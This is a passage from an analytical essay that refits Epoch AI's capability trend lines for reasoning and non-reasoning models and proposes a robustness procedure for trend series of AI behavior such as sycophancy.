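The resulting slope of 7.3 is too high for a fair test. Epoch AI keeps each model's best score over all settings, and one of its earlier tables labels the Claude 3.7 Sonnet entry "64k thinking". Using 141.80 therefore puts a largely thinking-mode score into a series meant for models that answer without reasoning. The right value is the model's standard-mode score, which neither table contains.

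We can still calculate how much that missing score could matter. At 135.80 or below, Claude 3.7 Sonnet would not set a record, and the slope would stay at 6.4. Between 135.80 and 137.63, it would join GPT-4.5 on the frontier and raise the slope to at most 6.8. Just above 137.63, it would replace GPT-4.5 and the slope would return to 6.4, then rise with the score to 7.3 at 141.80. So if the standard-mode score is no higher than the best-setting score, the slope lies between 6.4 and 7.3, and this one label can't reverse the result of Epoch's comparison.

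Extending the line past GPT-4.5 requires later models that ran without reasoning, and there is little evidence about which ones did. Epoch's earlier table labels two of them "Instruct", the usual name for versions without a thinking mode. Both set records for the non-reasoning group, Kimi K2 with 140.58 in July 2025 and Qwen3-Max with 143.82 in September 2025. With these two, the slope is 7.8. Grok 3 would also set a record, at 139.07, but the table doesn't show which mode produced its score. Including it raises the slope only to 7.9.

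Qwen3-Max's score is somewhat uncertain, with a 90% interval from 140.52 to 157.77. Without Qwen3-Max and Grok 3, the slope is 7.0. The extension also has no models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, which is a larger problem. Anthropic's 2025 hybrids had a standard mode, but Epoch's tables give only one score per release. If those hybrids scored higher than Kimi K2 in standard mode, the extended line would be missing its best models.

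Removing GPT-4, which is clearly not a reasoning model, changes the slope the most. The line then starts at Claude 3 Opus and the slope rises to 10.8, while removing any one of the other nine points leaves it between 5.8 and 6.4. GPT-4 has this much influence because it came out in March 2023, almost a year before the next model.

The non-reasoning frontier rose by 0.3 points in about a year from GPT-4 to Claude 3 Opus, then by 11.1 points in about a year from Claude 3 Opus to GPT-4.5. A slope of 6.4 averages these two rates and does not match the progress in either year.

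The flat year may partly result from the choice of snapshot to represent GPT-4. The March 2023 version scores 126.19, with a 90% interval from 120.78 to 130.06, while the June version scores 121.92. If the June version represents GPT-4, an early version of GPT-4 Turbo also sets a record, and the slope becomes 9.5.

Adding Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 141.80 raises the slope by 0.9 points a year and starting at Claude 3 Opus raises it by 4.4, but making both changes raises it by 6.3, which is more than the sum of the two. The slope then differs from that of the reasoning line by 1.5 points a year, with a standard error of about 1.6, so the two slopes are no longer statistically distinguishable. This is an extreme case, because it uses Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score at its best setting.

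Reasoning models improved faster in every refit, but the claim that they improved more than twice as fast depends on starting the trend line for non-reasoning models with the March 2023 version of GPT-4.

### Why a frontier filter is risky for behavior

A frontier filter, which keeps only releases that set a record, makes sense for capability if the question is what the best available model can do. A weaker new release doesn't make the older, stronger one less capable. For behavior, the same filter would hide a decline, because it drops new releases that behave worse even though people use them.

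Keeping only record scores can be badly misleading, as OpenAI's policy-compliance scores for its Instant models show. On gore, this filter leaves GPT-5.1 Instant at 0.844 and GPT-5.3 Instant at 0.867, which looks like a small improvement. But GPT-5.5 Instant, the latest of the four models, has the lowest score. For sexual content involving minors, the filter would keep only GPT-5.1 Instant, because every later model scored lower.

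The filter also means that moving one release into a series can remove another, as moving Claude 3.7 Sonnet removes GPT-4.5, so correcting a single label can change two observations. A behavioral series should normally keep every release that meets the sorting rule.

### Changing the data and the curve

Refitting a straight line tests the labels but still assumes that the trend is linear. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) tested that assumption on four measures.

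| Measure | What it covers | Did progress accelerate? |
|---|---|---|
| ECI | Many benchmarks combined | Yes |
| METR's 50% time horizon, on a log scale | Length of mostly software tasks | Yes |
| Combined math index | Several mathematics tests | Yes |
| WeirdML V2 index | Unusual machine-learning tasks | No |

Epoch prepared the data for each measure in four ways. One used the frontier filter, and another used the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The other two turned the frontier into daily values, one by carrying each record forward until the next and the other by drawing a straight line between records. The straight line prevents a busier release schedule from looking like faster progress.

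Epoch then fitted eight curves to each dataset. The simplest was a single straight line. Another used separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, and a third was a line that could bend once, at a date chosen by the software. The other five allowed growth to speed up smoothly. The most extreme of these was a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date.

A flexible curve can fit old data well and still predict badly, so Epoch scored the curves on releases it had not used to fit them. For the ECI, it fitted each curve to data up to June 2024, predicted the later values, added the next observation and repeated the process. It measured prediction errors over several periods but decided beforehand to use six months as the main one.

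Finally, Epoch checked whether single observations decided the ranking. It removed one release at a time, or one block of days containing a tenth of the daily data, and compared the curves again. Any curve that beat the overall winner in at least 5% of these trials joined the set of best-performing curves. Epoch calls this an approximate check, not a formal statistical test.

Across the three measures that accelerated, fitting separate lines to reasoning and non-reasoning models gave the best predictions. Reasoning models made a one-off jump and then improved about two to three times as fast. But several smoothly accelerating curves did almost as well on individual measures, so the exact growth rate can't be established from this study. The conclusion that progress had sped up held under all four ways of preparing the data.

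WeirdML V2 is the exception, and a single straight line predicted it best. Epoch suggests this may be because models get only five attempts and no outside tools, a setup that recent training has not focused on. The index also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which makes a change in pace hard to detect.

The three measures that sped up cover mainly programming and mathematics, where reinforcement learning is easier to apply because a computer can check the answers. Epoch warns that progress on other tasks may not have accelerated. Few measures of behavior can be checked so simply, which is another reason not to assume that honesty or sycophancy changes at these rates.

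Epoch also calls the split "not a perfectly clean dichotomy". Within a few months, developers began to spend more computation on each answer, use more reinforcement learning after pretraining and release models that write out their reasoning. Sorting the models by reasoning therefore also sorts them, imperfectly, by the other two changes. The study varied the data and the curves but reports no refit with the models sorted differently, so its checks don't replace the refits above.

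### When did progress speed up?

If reasoning models caused the acceleration, it shouldn't have begun before they appeared. OpenAI released the first two, o1-preview and o1-mini, on 12 September 2024. Another analysis by Epoch AI, using data up to December 2025, dates the acceleration to 8 April 2024.

That analysis does not separate models by type. It fits one line that bends once to all 17 models that set an ECI record from December 2021 onward, trying 5,000 possible dates for the bend. The best fit rises by 8.3 points a year before April 2024 and 15.5 afterward. When Epoch resampled the data, 90% of the estimated dates fell between 17 March 2023 and 19 August 2024. That range ends more than three weeks before the first reasoning models were released.

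*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the ECI, also found a bend in April 2024, with progress 1.95 times as fast afterward. This is weak confirmation, because both analyses rely on Epoch's collection of benchmark scores. When Ho and colleagues tested their method on artificial data with no acceleration, they got false positives 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the length of the period. They recommend using the method to flag possible accelerations for further study.

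The method can also place a real acceleration too early. Epoch's bent line has to be continuous, so it can reach a higher level only by starting to climb sooner. On the day o1-mini came out, the reasoning line in the September 2026 analysis was 4.7 points above the non-reasoning line. If those two lines are extended, they cross in early February 2024, seven months before the first reasoning model. A bend in April 2024 is therefore compatible with a sudden change in September 2024.

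One of the 17 points may also have the wrong date. The table used to fit the bent line has a single entry for Gemini 1.5 Pro, with a score of 132.32 and a date of 24 May 2024. The September 2026 table has two, a May version at 127.17 and a September version at 132.69. The earlier table probably combined the later version's score with the earlier version's date. Without that point, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sets a record in June 2024, and a refit moves the bend by about five weeks, to mid-May, which is still before o1-preview.

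The best evidence for an early acceleration comes from the non-reasoning models. Their frontier gained 11.1 points in the year after Claude 3 Opus, compared with 0.3 in the year before. Reasoning can't directly explain this faster pace, but heavier use of reinforcement learning might, if developers adopted it before they released models that write out their reasoning. However, the size of the contrast depends on GPT-4's uncertain score. If the June 2023 snapshot is used instead, the earlier pace is about 6 points a year, which is still slower than the later one.

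METR's time horizons don't settle the matter. Epoch applied the same kind of fit to them and found a 40% acceleration in October 2024, just after the first reasoning models. An acceleration in both series also doesn't prove that both are right. *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that a shared flaw in measurement could produce both accelerations.

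The data support a faster pace after 2024 than before, but they don't establish a precise starting date or separate the effect of reasoning from other changes in training.

### A procedure for a behavioral series

The ECI slopes kept the same sign in every refit because capability rose in both groups. Behavioral scores can rise or fall over time, and the difference between modes may be as large as the change between releases, so a different assignment can more easily reverse a conclusion about behavior.

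The analyst should write down the main assignment rule before seeing any results, clearly enough that someone else could apply it to a list of releases with the scores hidden. A rule based on release date fails this standard once developers sell both kinds of model at the same time, so sorting each observation by the mode in which it was tested is better. For models that turn thinking on or off automatically, the rule must also state what share of responses must contain thinking for the run to count as thinking mode.

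The next task, also before seeing the results, is to list the alternatives a careful analyst could have chosen, such as a different mode for a hybrid, a different predecessor where two lines merge, or different shares for the models in a routed system. An assignment known to be wrong doesn't belong on the list, but it can still serve as a limit, as the thinking-mode score of Claude 3.7 Sonnet does in the ECI refits.

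The analyst then refits the trend under each alternative. Changing one decision at a time shows which ones matter, but the analyst should also combine the decisions that moved the slope most. Five decisions with two options each make only 32 combinations, which a computer can fit in seconds. Removing each release in turn is just as quick and would have shown GPT-4's influence.

The invented sycophancy series from earlier, in which release C is the hybrid, is small enough to show the result in full. The slopes below are in percentage points and assume evenly spaced releases.

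| Assignment | Values used | Change per release |
|---|---|---|
| Default model: A, C in standard mode, D | 30, 26, 24 | −2.0 |
| Thinking models only: B, C in thinking mode, D | 20, 22, 24 | +2.0 |
| All releases, C in standard mode | 30, 20, 26, 24 | −1.2 |
| All releases, C in thinking mode | 30, 20, 22, 24 | −1.6 |
| All releases, linked to standard mode with C's gap | 30, 24, 26, 28 | −0.4 |

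The fact that four of the five slopes are negative is not good evidence of a decline, because the assignments overlap heavily and an analyst could add more that give negative or positive slopes. The third and fourth also mix modes without correction, so they are hard to defend in a study of training. An accurate report would be: "The change ranges from −2.0 to +2.0 points per release. Sycophancy falls in the default model and rises among models that think." A reader interested in one of those groups can use its result, but the series as a whole has no clear direction.

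When every defensible assignment gives the same sign, the analyst can be confident that the direction doesn't depend on how the models were sorted, and can report the size as a range. For the ECI, the analyst would report that reasoning models improved faster, by a factor of 1.3 to 2.2, with 1.1 as an extreme lower limit.

The range shows only how much the slope varies across assignments. It is not a confidence interval, because each slope also has its own sampling error. A slope of −0.4 with a confidence interval from −1.5 to 0.7 doesn't establish a fall, even if every other assignment also gives a negative slope. The analyst should print an interval beside each result. The analyst should also avoid averaging the slopes, since the average depends on how many versions of each assignment happen to be on the list.

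With enough releases, the analyst can also use Epoch's prediction test by fitting the series to the earlier releases and checking which assignment best predicts the later ones. Epoch started each curve with at least four or five points. In a behavioral series of eight releases, that would leave three or four for the test, enough to identify a very poor assignment but not to choose between two reasonable ones.

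Analysts can copy the table below for a real series. They fill in the first two columns before running the fits and delete any row that doesn't apply.

| Assignment | Releases and modes included | Change per release | 95% interval | Same sign as the main rule? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main rule | | | | |
| Hybrids in the other mode | | | | |
| Another effort setting | | | | |
| Another snapshot under the same name | | | | |
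| Another predecessor at a merge or split | | | | |
| Other usage shares for a routed system | | | | |
| Linking gap at the low end of its interval | | | | |
| Linking gap at the high end of its interval | | | | |
| Each release removed in turn (lowest and highest slope) | | | | |
| The two most influential changes combined | | | | |
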